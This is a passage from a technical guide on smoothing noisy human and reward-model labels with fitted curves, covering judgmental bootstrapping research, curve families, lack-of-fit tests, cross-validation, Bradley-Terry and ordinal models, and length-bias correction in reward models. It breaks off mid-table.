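The oldest evidence on smoothed judgements comes from psychology, where researchers from the 1960s onwards fitted formulas to experts' judgements and tested whether the formulas predicted more accurately than the experts did. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes the method as regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used, which produces a model that applies the expert's rules consistently. The method is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data. These studies are useful here because they include actual outcomes, so we can check the accuracy of both the raw and the fitted judgements.

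Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 personality-test scores per patient to rate, on an 11-step scale, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the test scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

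The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions at 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula fitted to their ratings was more accurate than they were. The improvement was small, but it required no new information about the patients. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

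The *lens model equation* explains when this happens. It splits a judge's rating into the part that a linear formula reproduces and the part left over, and splits the true outcome in the same way. The correlation between judgement and outcome, $r_a$, is then

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the linear formula that imitates them, so it is high if the judge sticks closely to a linear rule. $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear formula for predicting it. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and is high if the judge weighs the information roughly as the best formula does. $C$ is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. If $C$ is positive, the judge tends to depart from the imitating formula in the right direction.

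The formula that imitates the judge has no leftover part, so its correlation with the outcome is just $G R_e$. It is more accurate than the judge when

$$G R_e (1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by not following the formula consistently. The right side is the accuracy the judge gains from departures that contain valid information. If the departures are pure noise, $C$ and the right side are both zero, so the formula is always at least as accurate as the judge, provided it has some validity. The formula can be less accurate than the judge only if the judge knows something the formula leaves out.

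Goldberg's patients came from seven samples, and two of them went in opposite directions. The figures are averages over the 29 psychologists.

| | Sample of 200 patients | Sample of 181 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the two formulas, $G$ | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Predictability of the outcome, $R_e$ | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Consistency of the judge, $R_s$ | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of the leftovers, $C$ | 0.05 | 0.19 |
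| Accuracy of the judge, $r_a$ | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy of the formula, $G R_e$ | 0.48 | 0.13 |

In the sample of 200, inconsistency lowered the psychologists' accuracy by 0.74 × 0.65 × 0.16, or about 0.08, and their departures from the formula raised it by only 0.02. The formula was more accurate by about 0.05, and each of the 29 formulas was more accurate than its psychologist. In the sample of 181, the psychologists weighed the scores poorly, so following their formula more consistently would have raised their accuracy by only 0.03. Their departures from it added 0.10, half of their total accuracy, and a developer who smoothed these ratings would have lost that half.

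$R_s$ hardly differs between the two samples. A high $R_s$ means the formula reproduces the ratings well, but it doesn't show whether the residuals are noise. Testing that requires the outcome, or at least an independent set of careful judgements.

The other results in Goldberg's paper agree with the break-even rule. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a formula fitted to that average reached 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula's misfit outweighed the little noise it could still remove. The formula's advantage also shrank when it was fitted to fewer profiles, consistent with the noise term $pv/n$. In the sample of 200, its average advantage was 0.05 when Goldberg fitted it to all the profiles, 0.04 with 66 profiles and 0.01 with 33, which is three profiles for each of its 11 weights.

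A fitted formula can help even when its shape is known to be wrong. Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge figures that varied in size, shape and colour. The correct answer depended on combinations of these features, so no linear formula could match it exactly. After training, one participant's judgements had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct values, and a linear formula fitted to those judgements reached 0.89. The formula did better because its wrong shape caused less error than the participant's inconsistency.

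Fitting a trend doesn't correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula based on their judgements will also give it the wrong weight. If the developer's raters share a fondness for long answers, for example, the fitted trend will also give length too much weight.

It's also not clear how much of the improvement comes from capturing the judge's rule. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes argued that linear models with random weights were superior to real judges. Dawes and Corrigan reported the same in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974), where the weights were random except that each had the right sign. If such formulas outperform the judges, much of the advantage may come from choosing relevant information and combining it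 simply. In the ten-level example, that would mean much of the improvement came from the developer's choice of covariate and curve, and less from the raters.

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, linked the equation to results from many studies and concluded that replacing judges with formulas fitted to their own judgments would improve accuracy slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He considered the method safe to apply blindly where nobody can check the outcome, which is also the case when smoothing ratings of AI answers.

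The later evidence supports the average improvement more than the blind application. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper, combined 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with nearly 320,000 individual judgements. On average the judges' accuracy was 0.55 and that of their formulas 0.64. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), uses a somewhat different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.)

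The gain of 0.09 is probably higher than you would get in practice. Karelaia and Hogarth set $C$ to zero for the many experiments that didn't report it. This is reasonable for laboratory tasks with a linear answer, but it assumes that the judges' departures from their formulas contain no information. They also calculated the formulas' accuracy from the same judgements used to fit them, and they note that a real test requires new cases. The average gain was 0.06 in field studies, compared with 0.10 in the laboratory.

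The gain almost disappeared for experts, whose accuracy averaged 0.49. Their formulas had an advantage of only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices. Experts' departures from the formula were also better informed, with an average $C$ of 0.17 against 0.03 for novices. A developer may therefore gain less from fitting a curve to specialists' ratings than to crowd workers' ratings. This is uncertain, since only 27 of the tasks involved experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found no clear evidence that expertise matters.

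Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, since people rarely get this in real decisions. They too found that formulas were more accurate overall, but the judge was more accurate in ten of their 39 results from medicine, business, education and psychology. The formula was more accurate in 28, and one was a tie. The median gain from using the formula was 0.04, but some losses were much larger. When clinicians estimated IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, replacing them with their formulas reduced the correlation with measured IQ by 0.14 and 0.17 in two comparisons. Formulas did better where the outcome was objective, such as sales or bankruptcy, than where it was a test score or another person's opinion. The quality of an explanation is closer to a test score or an opinion.

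Another difference is that people who rate AI outputs see information that a curve in one covariate leaves out. Goldberg's psychologists saw only the 11 scores, and the formula used all of them. A person who rates an explanation of how a dishwasher works reads the whole text and can notice a wrong step, a confusing sentence or a missing warning, none of which is measured by its level of detail. The rater's departures from the curve are therefore likely to contain more valid information than the psychologists' departures from the formula did. Karelaia and Hogarth's data are consistent with this. Formulas improved accuracy by an average of 0.10 when researchers gave judges the relevant information in numerical form, but by 0.05 when judges had to find or infer it themselves. The average $C$ was 0.03 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. For ratings of whole answers, this favours partial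 pooling, which keeps some of each residual, over replacing the raw labels outright.

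## Choosing and fitting the curve

To train on a fitted trend, a developer chooses a covariate and a family of curves, fits the curve, checks it and writes the new labels into the training data. The developer should choose the covariate and the family before looking at the labels, because some combination will follow the noise closely if enough are tried.

### Choosing the covariate

The developer needs a reason to expect quality to change gradually with the covariate. For example, if the covariate is the length of an explanation of a household device, a one-sentence answer leaves out steps, while a several-page answer makes them hard to find. The developer can therefore expect quality to rise with length and then fall, and can test for that shape.

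A developer can choose from many covariates. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) computes word counts, readability scores, formatting, sentiment and counts of connecting words for each response, and has a language model score qualities such as clarity and conciseness. If a developer tests twenty covariates unrelated to the ratings, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level. Some covariates, such as word count and sentence count, are also highly correlated, so a fit can't reliably separate their effects.

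How the developer measures the covariate also matters. Random errors in measuring the level of detail tend to flatten the fitted curve. If the same raters judge both detail and quality, a rater in a generous mood scores both higher, which helps create a false trend.

With answers to many prompts, the developer should give each prompt its own height and let all prompts share one shape:

$$y_{qi} = a_q + f(c_{qi}) + \text{noise}$$

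Here $y_{qi}$ is the label of answer $i$ to prompt $q$, $a_q$ is the prompt's height, $c_{qi}$ is the answer's covariate and $f$ is the shared curve. Suppose hard prompts get longer answers and lower ratings. A single curve through all the answers could then fall with length even if the longer answer is better for every prompt. The separate heights prevent this but add one parameter per prompt. With 200 prompts and five answers each, that is 200 parameters for 1,000 labels, so the fitted values keep at least a fifth of the noise variance.

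### Choosing the family

| Family | What it assumes | Parameters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Each step in the covariate adds the same amount | 2 | Has no peak |
| Quadratic | One peak or dip, with the same shape on both sides | 3 | Bends ever more steeply outside the data |
| Logistic | An S-shaped rise from a floor to a ceiling | 4, or 2 if the floor and ceiling are known | Can't fall after a rise |
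| Isotonic | The label never falls as the covariate rises | About the number of steps in the fit | Flattens every decline |
| Smoothing spline | The slope changes gradually | Between 2 and the number of items | Rounds off jumps |
| LOWESS | The trend is nearly straight within each neighbourhood | Depends on the neighbourhood size | Needs many items close together |
| Gaussian process | Items with similar covariates have similar true values | Depends on how far the similarity extends | Relies on a good estimate of that distance |

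With only ten items, a line or a quadratic is usually the safest choice. The flexible families need more data, but the developer doesn't have to know the trend's shape in advance.

*Isotonic regression* fits the labels as closely as possible with a curve that never falls. Whenever two neighbouring labels are in the wrong order, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no neighbours are out of order. Labels of 3, 5 and 4 become 3, 4.5 and 4.5.

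Researchers often use this method to convert an automatic judge's scores to a human scale, with the judge's score as the covariate. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) did this with 300 expert-panel scores of diagnoses by language models. The automatic judges were stricter than the experts, so the fit raised the judges' scores. Because the scale still ended at 5, the raised scores were closer together near the top, which would make it harder for a developer to tell good answers from excellent ones.

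An isotonic curve, which never falls, can't reverse the order of two items, as *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) points out in a comparison of 17 calibration methods. If a reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order, an isotonic fit to its scores alone can at best give them equal values.

Adding a second covariate removes this limit. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) first combine the judge's score and the response's length in a spline, then apply isotonic regression to the spline's ranking. A short response can then rank above a long one that the judge scored higher. They report that including length improved the ranking of the language models they compared. Their reference labels came from GPT-5, so the gain is in agreement with a stronger automatic judge and may not carry over to human ratings.

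A *smoothing spline* balances closeness to the labels against bending:

$$\min_f \; \sum_i \big(y_i - f(c_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \int f''(c)^2\,dc$$

The second derivative $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for bending. A very large $\lambda$ gives a straight line, while a $\lambda$ near zero gives an unsmoothed curve that passes through every label.

*LOWESS*, or locally weighted regression, fits a separate straight line around each item. The developer chooses a bandwidth, the fraction of the data to use for each line. With ten levels and a bandwidth of 0.7, the fit for level 4 uses the seven nearest levels, 1 to 7. Under the usual weighting formula, level 4 gets a weight of 1, levels 3 and 5 get 0.89, levels 2 and 6 get 0.35, and levels 1 and 7 get zero. The fitted value for level 4 is the height of the weighted line at that level.

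Huang and colleagues chose LOWESS over a plain average of nearby scores. A plain average needs a neighbourhood small enough for the trend to be flat inside it but large enough to contain many responses. LOWESS fits a local line, which can follow a slope, so the neighbourhood can be wider. The smallest fit used 5,970 responses, which was enough data for a flexible method.

They used the robust version, which refits several times and gives less weight to items with large residuals, so a few extreme scores don't distort the curve. However, if the level-4 answer really is bad, the robust version treats its score as an outlier and pulls the fitted value further towards its neighbours.

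A *Gaussian process* starts from a guess about how similar the true values of two items are, given the distance between their covariates. A common choice is

$$K_{ij} = \tau^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_i-c_j)^2}{2\ell^2}\right), \qquad \hat f = m + K(K+vI)^{-1}(y-m)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values around an overall level $m$, $\ell$ is the distance over which they stay similar, $v$ is the noise variance of a raw label and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\ell$ is tiny, neighbours carry no information about each other, and each label just moves towards $m$ with weight $\tau^2/(\tau^2+v)$ on the raw value. That is partial pooling towards a flat line. A larger $\ell$ makes each fitted value draw on its neighbours. The method uses the measured noise directly and gives a margin of error for every fitted value, though both depend on the guess about similarity.

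To compare flexible curves with simple ones, we need a way to count their parameters. Suppose that raising item $i$'s raw label by one point raises its own fitted value by $h_i$ points. The *effective number of parameters* is the sum of these sensitivities:

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i h_i$$

For a quadratic, the sum is exactly 3. For LOWESS without the robust step, on ten evenly spaced levels, it is about 3.5 with a bandwidth of 0.7 and 4.8 with a bandwidth of 0.5. The developer can use this number as an approximate $p$ in the break-even rule. Choosing the bandwidth by looking at the labels adds flexibility that the sum does not include.

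### Fitting the ten levels

Here are the ten averages for the household-device answers. We made them by adding random noise to a known curve, $5 - 0.08(x-6)^2$, where $x$ is the level of detail, so we can check the fit against the true values. The fitted values are from a least-squares quadratic.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.50 | 3.25 | 4.50 | 5.25 | 4.25 | 5.75 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4.25 |
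| Fitted value | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.36 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.97 | 4.89 | 4.67 | 4.31 | 3.80 |
| True value | 3.00 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 4.68 | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.92 | 4.68 | 4.28 | 3.72 |

The fitted curve is $4.97 - 0.071(x-5.94)^2$. On this curve, level 5 is 0.20 points better than level 4, close to the true difference of 0.24. The averages zigzag from level 4 to level 10, and a model trained on them would learn that level 5 is a full point worse.

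The root-mean-square error falls from 0.55 points for the averages to 0.10 for the fitted values, but a fit this close happens only about 4% of the time. With three parameters, ten items and a noise variance of 0.36, the expected error is $\sqrt{3 \times 0.36/10}$, or about 0.33.

Other families do worse on these data. The straight line misses the true values by 0.59 points, slightly more than the raw averages do. Isotonic regression gives 3.38 for levels 1 and 2, 4.50 for level 3 and 4.64 for everything above. Its overall error of 0.40 is lower than the raw averages' error, but its value for level 10 is almost a point too high because it can't represent the decline. LOWESS with a bandwidth of 0.7 gives 4.65 for level 4, close to the true 4.68.

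### Testing for lack of fit

In practice the true values are unknown, so the developer compares the residuals with the measured noise, as in the rough check for the break-even rule. The *lack-of-fit test* does this by dividing the sum of the squared residuals by the noise variance:

$$X^2 = \frac{1}{v}\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2$$

If the family contains the true curve and the noise is normal, $X^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-p$ degrees of freedom, so it averages $n-p$. A value above the 5% limit suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. With $v = 0.36$, the results are:

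| Curve | $X^2$ | Degrees of freedom | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 16.4 | 9 | 16.9 |
| Straight line | 15.5 | 8 | 15.5 |
| Quadratic | 8.1 | 7 | 14.1 |
| Cubic | 8.0 | 6 | 12.6 |

The quadratic passes the test comfortably, and the straight line is at the limit. But the flat line also passes narrowly, even though the true values rise by two points and then fall by more than one. With so few levels, the test can easily miss a wrong shape, so a pass is weak evidence that the shape is right.

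A more sensitive check compares two curves directly. A useless extra parameter lowers $X^2$ by 1 on average and by more than 3.8 only 5% of the time. Going from the straight line to the quadratic lowers it by 7.4, which is strong evidence of a bend. Going from the quadratic to the cubic lowers it by less than 0.1, which gives no reason to add a fourth parameter. The figures for a useless parameter apply only if the developer planned the comparison in advance.

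The limits also apply only when $v$ is known. If the developer estimates it from the same forty ratings, after removing the raters' offsets, the estimate has only 27 degrees of freedom. The straight line's limit then rises from 15.5 to about 18.4, so the line passes, though the evidence for a bend remains.

A developer can't tell from a failed test whether the error is in an item's ratings or in the curve. If all four raters overlooked the same mistake in an answer, the answer's residual is large but their ratings agree, so the estimate of $v$ doesn't include the error. But a systematic error that changes smoothly with detail leaves no residual to test.

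### Cross-validation

To check a curve by cross-validation, the developer leaves out part of the data, fits the curve to the rest and predicts the left-out labels. The developer repeats this with other parts until every label has been predicted.

To check the curve on ratings left out of the fit, the developer should leave out all the ratings of a level together, or all the answers to a prompt. Four ratings of one answer share that answer's peculiarities, such as an unusually clear example. If three of them stay in the fit, a very flexible curve can predict the fourth by matching those three, which doesn't test whether neighbouring levels predict this one. Answers to the same prompt cause the same problem because they share its difficulty and often its raters. When each prompt has its own height, the developer can't predict the height of a left-out prompt, so the check should compare the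 predicted and actual differences between that prompt's answers.

For the ten levels, the mean squared prediction error is 0.73 for the flat line, 0.87 for the straight line, 0.64 for the quadratic and 1.31 for the cubic. Each figure includes about 0.36 from noise in the left-out average. The quadratic has the lowest error, but ten levels are too few to establish such a small difference from the flat line. The cubic does badly mostly because it has to extrapolate at levels 1 and 10.

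In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) used isotonic regression to convert language models' scores of workplace tasks to workers' ratings on a nine-point scale. They checked the conversion on held-out data, dividing the data into five parts and keeping each task's ratings together. Before the conversion, the average error was as large as 3.2 points. Afterwards, it was at most 0.003 points for every judge with nearly complete data. But the best converted scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, though this understates how well the scores track quality because the ratings are noisy. Predicting the average rating for every response removed the average error just as well, so removing it doesn't show that a curve is useful. Lyu and Thompson also warn against fitting and checking on the same rows. An isotonic fit always matches the average of the labels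 it was fitted to, so its average residual there is zero whether or not it predicts anything.

Cross-validation can also supply the new labels. In an ordinary fit, each item's own noise affects its fitted value. Even with a quadratic, level 1 has a sensitivity $h_1$ of 0.62, so if its raw label is a point too high, its fitted value is 0.62 points too high. A very flexible curve has sensitivities close to 1 and returns the raw labels almost unchanged. If each item's new label comes from a fit that excluded that item, the item's own noise can't affect the label.

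This also simplifies partial pooling, because the errors in the raw label and the fitted value are then unrelated. The developer can estimate the error of the fitted values by subtracting $v$ from the held-out prediction error, then use that estimate in place of $B^2$ in the formula for the weight.

Excluding each item from the fit that predicts its value can do harm when there are few items. A quadratic fitted without level 10 predicts 3.08 there, while the ordinary fit gives 3.80 and the true value is 3.72. The exclusion is worthwhile for flexible curves with plenty of data. It makes hardly any difference with thousands of items and a curve with only a few effective parameters, because each item then has very little influence on its own fitted value.

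### Writing the labels back

The developer replaces each raw label with its fitted or pooled value, and should keep the raw label, the number of ratings and the covariate alongside it. These are needed to refit the curve later or to find the answers it changed most. Rounding the fitted values to whole numbers would erase much of the trend, since the values for levels 4 to 8 would all become 5. The developer should also avoid using the curve for answers outside the range of the data. At level 14, for example, this quadratic gives 0.36, below the bottom of the rating scale.

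Fitted values vary less than raw ones, so the developer should recheck any cut-off that training applies to the labels. Three of the ten averages are at least 5.0, but none of the fitted values are. Lyu and Thompson measured this effect by counting responses rated 7 or higher. After conversion to the workers' scale, the share of these responses was still off by 10.7 percentage points for the median judge. Fitting the probability that a response reaches 7, instead of its average rating, reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less. If training depends on whether an answer passes a threshold, the developer should therefore fit the curve to the probability of passing it.

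### Curves for pairwise choices

A developer with choices instead of ratings can put the curve inside the Bradley-Terry model. The score of a response becomes a function of its covariate, $r = f(c)$, and for a quadratic $f(c) = \beta_1 c + \beta_2 c^2$ this gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_1(c_A - c_B) + \beta_2(c_A^2 - c_B^2)\big)$$

This is logistic regression without a constant term. The curve's overall height cancels, so the quadratic has two parameters instead of three. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces linear versions of this approach to Springall in 1973 and spline versions to De Soete and Winsberg in 1993.

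The developer should include pairs that are far apart in detail, because pairs at the same level add nothing to the estimate of the curve. If the curve from the example held on the Bradley-Terry scale, level 6 would beat level 1 in 88% of choices but level 5 in only 52%.

Most pairs have only one recorded choice, so the developer can't use repeated labels to test for lack of fit. The developer can instead compare the curves' log-loss on prompts held out from fitting. A model that gives every response a 50% chance of being chosen has a log-loss of 0.693, so a useful curve must have a lower loss.

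To preserve some of the information specific to each response, the developer can add a separate term for each response to the curve and penalise large values, which is equivalent to partial pooling. Giving each item its own covariate weights as well is riskier. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) does this for recommendation algorithms, so $n$ algorithms and $d$ covariates need $n(d+1)$ parameters, or 40 for ten algorithms and three covariates. According to the paper, the simple version of this model tends to overfit and estimate little or no covariate effect.

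Covariates can also describe the comparison itself. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives each item a merit and adds terms for factors such as the judge's experience, time pressure and the order of presentation. A term for order would estimate how much raters favour the response they read second, if the developer randomised the order. In Wang and colleagues' data, stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so the term could reflect quality as well as position.

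*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) uses time as the covariate and lets each team's strength change gradually. In a simulation where every pair of 50 teams met once at each of 50 time points, the dynamic model performed better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But the simulated strengths did change gradually, so the result shows that smoothing helps when that assumption is true.

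### Bounded and ordered labels

A rating scale has ends, and its steps may not be equal. Raters may find it easier to move from 4 to 5 than from 6 to 7, and a least-squares curve can predict an 8 on a seven-point scale. *Ordinal regression* avoids both problems. It assumes that a rater perceives quality on a continuous scale and reports the interval it falls in:

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma\big(\zeta_k - f(c)\big)$$

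The thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \dots$ mark the boundaries between ratings, so a seven-point scale has six. The fit estimates them together with the curve. The new label is the model's predicted average rating, which always stays on the scale. The household-device averages lie between 3.25 and 5.75, well away from the ends, so the plain quadratic is adequate for them. The ordinal version matters more when most ratings are a 6 or a 7.

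The same model works for graded preferences such as "slightly better" and "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues replace $f(c)$ with the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses, and learn the thresholds while training the reward model. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative values for preferring the other response. A two-point lead then gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "better" and 20% of "slightly better". The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the other response.

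Earlier methods set the value of each preference grade by hand. One subtracts a fixed margin from the score gap, such as 3 points for the strongest preference, and another multiplies the loss by the preference strength. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models from scratch, the model trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while the models trained with the margin or with only wins and losses both scored 91.5.

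In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead define each grade numerically in the annotators' instructions. For example, "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, so the developer trains on a label of 0.75. They assume that these labels are correct on average, in which case finer grades reduce noise. If 80% of people prefer a response, a win-or-loss label has a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also record a tie as 0.5, the variance can fall to 0.06. The assumption is demanding because annotators have to estimate how many other people would agree with them.

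Afsharrad and colleagues compared learned thresholds with three hand-set methods, using three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Their best version, which uses the same thresholds for both responses, had the highest average of the four methods in seven of the twelve comparisons, so its advantage was inconsistent. A version that gives each response its own thresholds has twice as many, and it did worse than the shared version in ten of the twelve comparisons, as one would expect if the extra parameters mostly fitted noise.

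They also report that the average size of a ranking error on RewardBench fell from 3.8 points with the plain Bradley-Terry model to 0.5. Some of that drop may reflect a smaller scale, because reward scores have no fixed unit and the training penalises large thresholds, which can shrink the whole scale. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the unit, fell from 433 to 282.

The paper's noise experiments corrupted between 25% and 100% of the training labels. In one series, each corrupted label moved one grade up or down with equal probability. The RewardBench average was 0.84 with clean labels and stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 even when every label was corrupted. The paper calls this "systematic shift noise", but shifts in both directions mostly cancel, so it is closer to random noise as defined here. A one-grade shift also can't turn a win into a loss. The experiment therefore shows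 that the method tolerates imprecise grades, but it doesn't test a shared preference for long answers.

In the other series, a random grade replaced each corrupted label. The RewardBench average fell to 0.80 with 25% of the labels corrupted, 0.76 with 50%, 0.72 with 75% and 0.53 with 100%. The paper describes the 25% result as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench, the second benchmark (0.655 and 0.654), but the RewardBench average dropped by about 0.04. That drop could be chance, because the results for one-grade shifts also varied by nearly 0.04 without getting steadily worse. A random grade reverses the winner about 43% of the time, so 25% corruption reversed only about 11% of the pairs, less than the 16% to 25% implied by the agreement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

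## Deciding whether to keep the trend or remove it

A developer who has fitted a curve of score against length can train on the curve or subtract it from the scores, and the same answers can rank very differently depending on which they choose. Here are five invented answers to one question about a dishwasher, scored by a reward model. The least-squares line through the scores rises by 0.5 points per 100 words.

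| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Fitted value (keep the trend) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Residual (remove the trend) | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

The developer should keep the fitted values if longer answers score higher because they explain more, and the residuals if the reward model merely favours length. The choice affects the ranking, because the 100-word answer comes last by fitted value but first by residual.

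Often the trend is a mixture of the two. Let $f(L)$ be the height of the curve at length $L$, $b(L)$ the part of that height that comes from a mere preference for length, and $e$ the answer's residual. Both choices are then special cases of

$$\text{new label} = f(L) - b(L) + w\,e$$

Training on the fitted values sets $b$ and $w$ to zero. Partial pooling also sets $b$ to zero but uses a $w$ between 0 and 1. Subtracting the whole curve sets $b = f$ and $w = 1$. The developer must therefore decide how much of the curve is bias and how much of the residual is noise. Repeated labels help only with estimating the noise.

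Subtracting the curve also leaves the noise in the scores. The 100-word answer's lead of 0.6 points could be due to chance, and if it is, a developer who keeps the full residual trains on noise.

### Post-hoc reward calibration

Huang and colleagues, who split a score into a true reward and an error that depends on length, treat the whole curve as error. To estimate the true difference $\hat\Delta^*$ between two responses, they take the difference in their scores $r$ and subtract the difference in the height of the LOWESS curve $\hat r$ at their lengths $c$, measured in characters:

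$$\hat\Delta^* = r(x_1) - r(x_2) - \big[\hat r(c(x_1)) - \hat r(c(x_2))\big]$$

The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Independence:** for any two lengths, the true difference in quality between responses of those lengths averages zero.
- **Sufficient density:** there are enough responses near every length to estimate the average score there.
- **Continuity:** the bias changes slowly with length, so responses of similar length have similar bias.

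Subtracting the length trend from the scores is justified if true quality is independent of length, because any gap between the average scores at two lengths must then be bias. Confirming this independence requires more than the scores.

The curve also pools responses to all prompts without giving each prompt its own height, so differences between prompts can look like length bias.

Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models. Combined with a fixed length penalty, it raised the RewardBench score by 3.11 points on average. Four models' scores fell slightly, by about a point at most. Without the penalty, the average gain was 2.93 points and five models' scores fell. Models with a stronger preference for length tended to gain more.

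RewardBench favours short responses, since always picking the shorter one gives 60% accuracy overall and 90% on the hard chat set. Huang and colleagues tried multiplying the curve by a constant before subtracting it, and a constant of 1.4 gave the best average result. That removes more than the whole trend, so the corrected models tend to score shorter responses higher. Part of the 3.11-point gain may therefore come from the benchmark's own length pattern, and a developer whose prompts need longer answers should expect a smaller gain.

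They also used the corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five responses to each instruction, then trained language models on these pairs with DPO. The next table gives the models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In this test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and a regression adjusts the result for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

| Language model and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Fixed penalty | LOWESS subtraction |
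|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

Subtracting the curve raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points over the original scores, but only 1 to 4 points over a simple penalty. The Llama model's answers, initially 1,967 characters long, grew to about 2,400 with the original scores and shrank to about 1,860 with the corrected ones.

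The length-controlled win rate also treats the effect of length as something to remove, so it isn't a neutral test of the independence assumption. The average over eight other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, provides a separate check. DPO lowered this average in every case, but by less with the corrected scores. For Gemma with the GRM reward model, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original scores and to 58.3 with the corrected ones.

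A partial correction can give most of the benefit. For Llama with the GRM reward model, subtracting 60% of the curve gave a win rate of 49.8, close to the 50.5 from subtracting all of it.

The same method works for other style features. Huang and colleagues used the number of headers, lists and bold phrases as the covariate, and the RewardBench score rose by 1.86 points on average. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest the two features may be correlated, which the method doesn't take into account.

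### Fixed penalties, linear control and learned curves

A fixed length penalty subtracts the same amount for every extra character. Huang and colleagues used 0.001 points, so 1,000 extra characters lowered a response's score by one point. This is easy to apply, but reward models have different scales, and a one-point penalty that is heavy when scores typically differ by two points is trivial when they differ by fifty.

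A language model's win rate can vary depending on whether it is asked for normal, brief or detailed answers. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, this variation was 37.8% both before and after applying the fixed penalty, and 11.8% after LOWESS subtraction. LOWESS fits a curve to the scores, so it adapts to the reward model's scale automatically.

A straight line can also be the wrong shape for the trend. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use a small neural network to learn the shape. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train the small network to predict each response's score from its length alone. Finally, they continue training the reward model on human preferences while penalising any correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. They alternate between training the two models, so the fitted curve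 is updated as the bias changes.

The learned curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words), then became much flatter and sometimes fell slightly. Subtracting a single straight line fitted to such data would remove too little per token from short responses and too much from long ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a fixed penalty and with ODIN, which gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and controls their linear relationship with length. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B. The first three numeric columns give the reward model's agreement with human choices, and the last three are for a language model after DPO on the reward model's labels. Win rates are against the language model before DPO.

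| Method | Agreement, all pairs | Humans chose the longer response | Humans chose the shorter response | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 61.7 | 1,089 |
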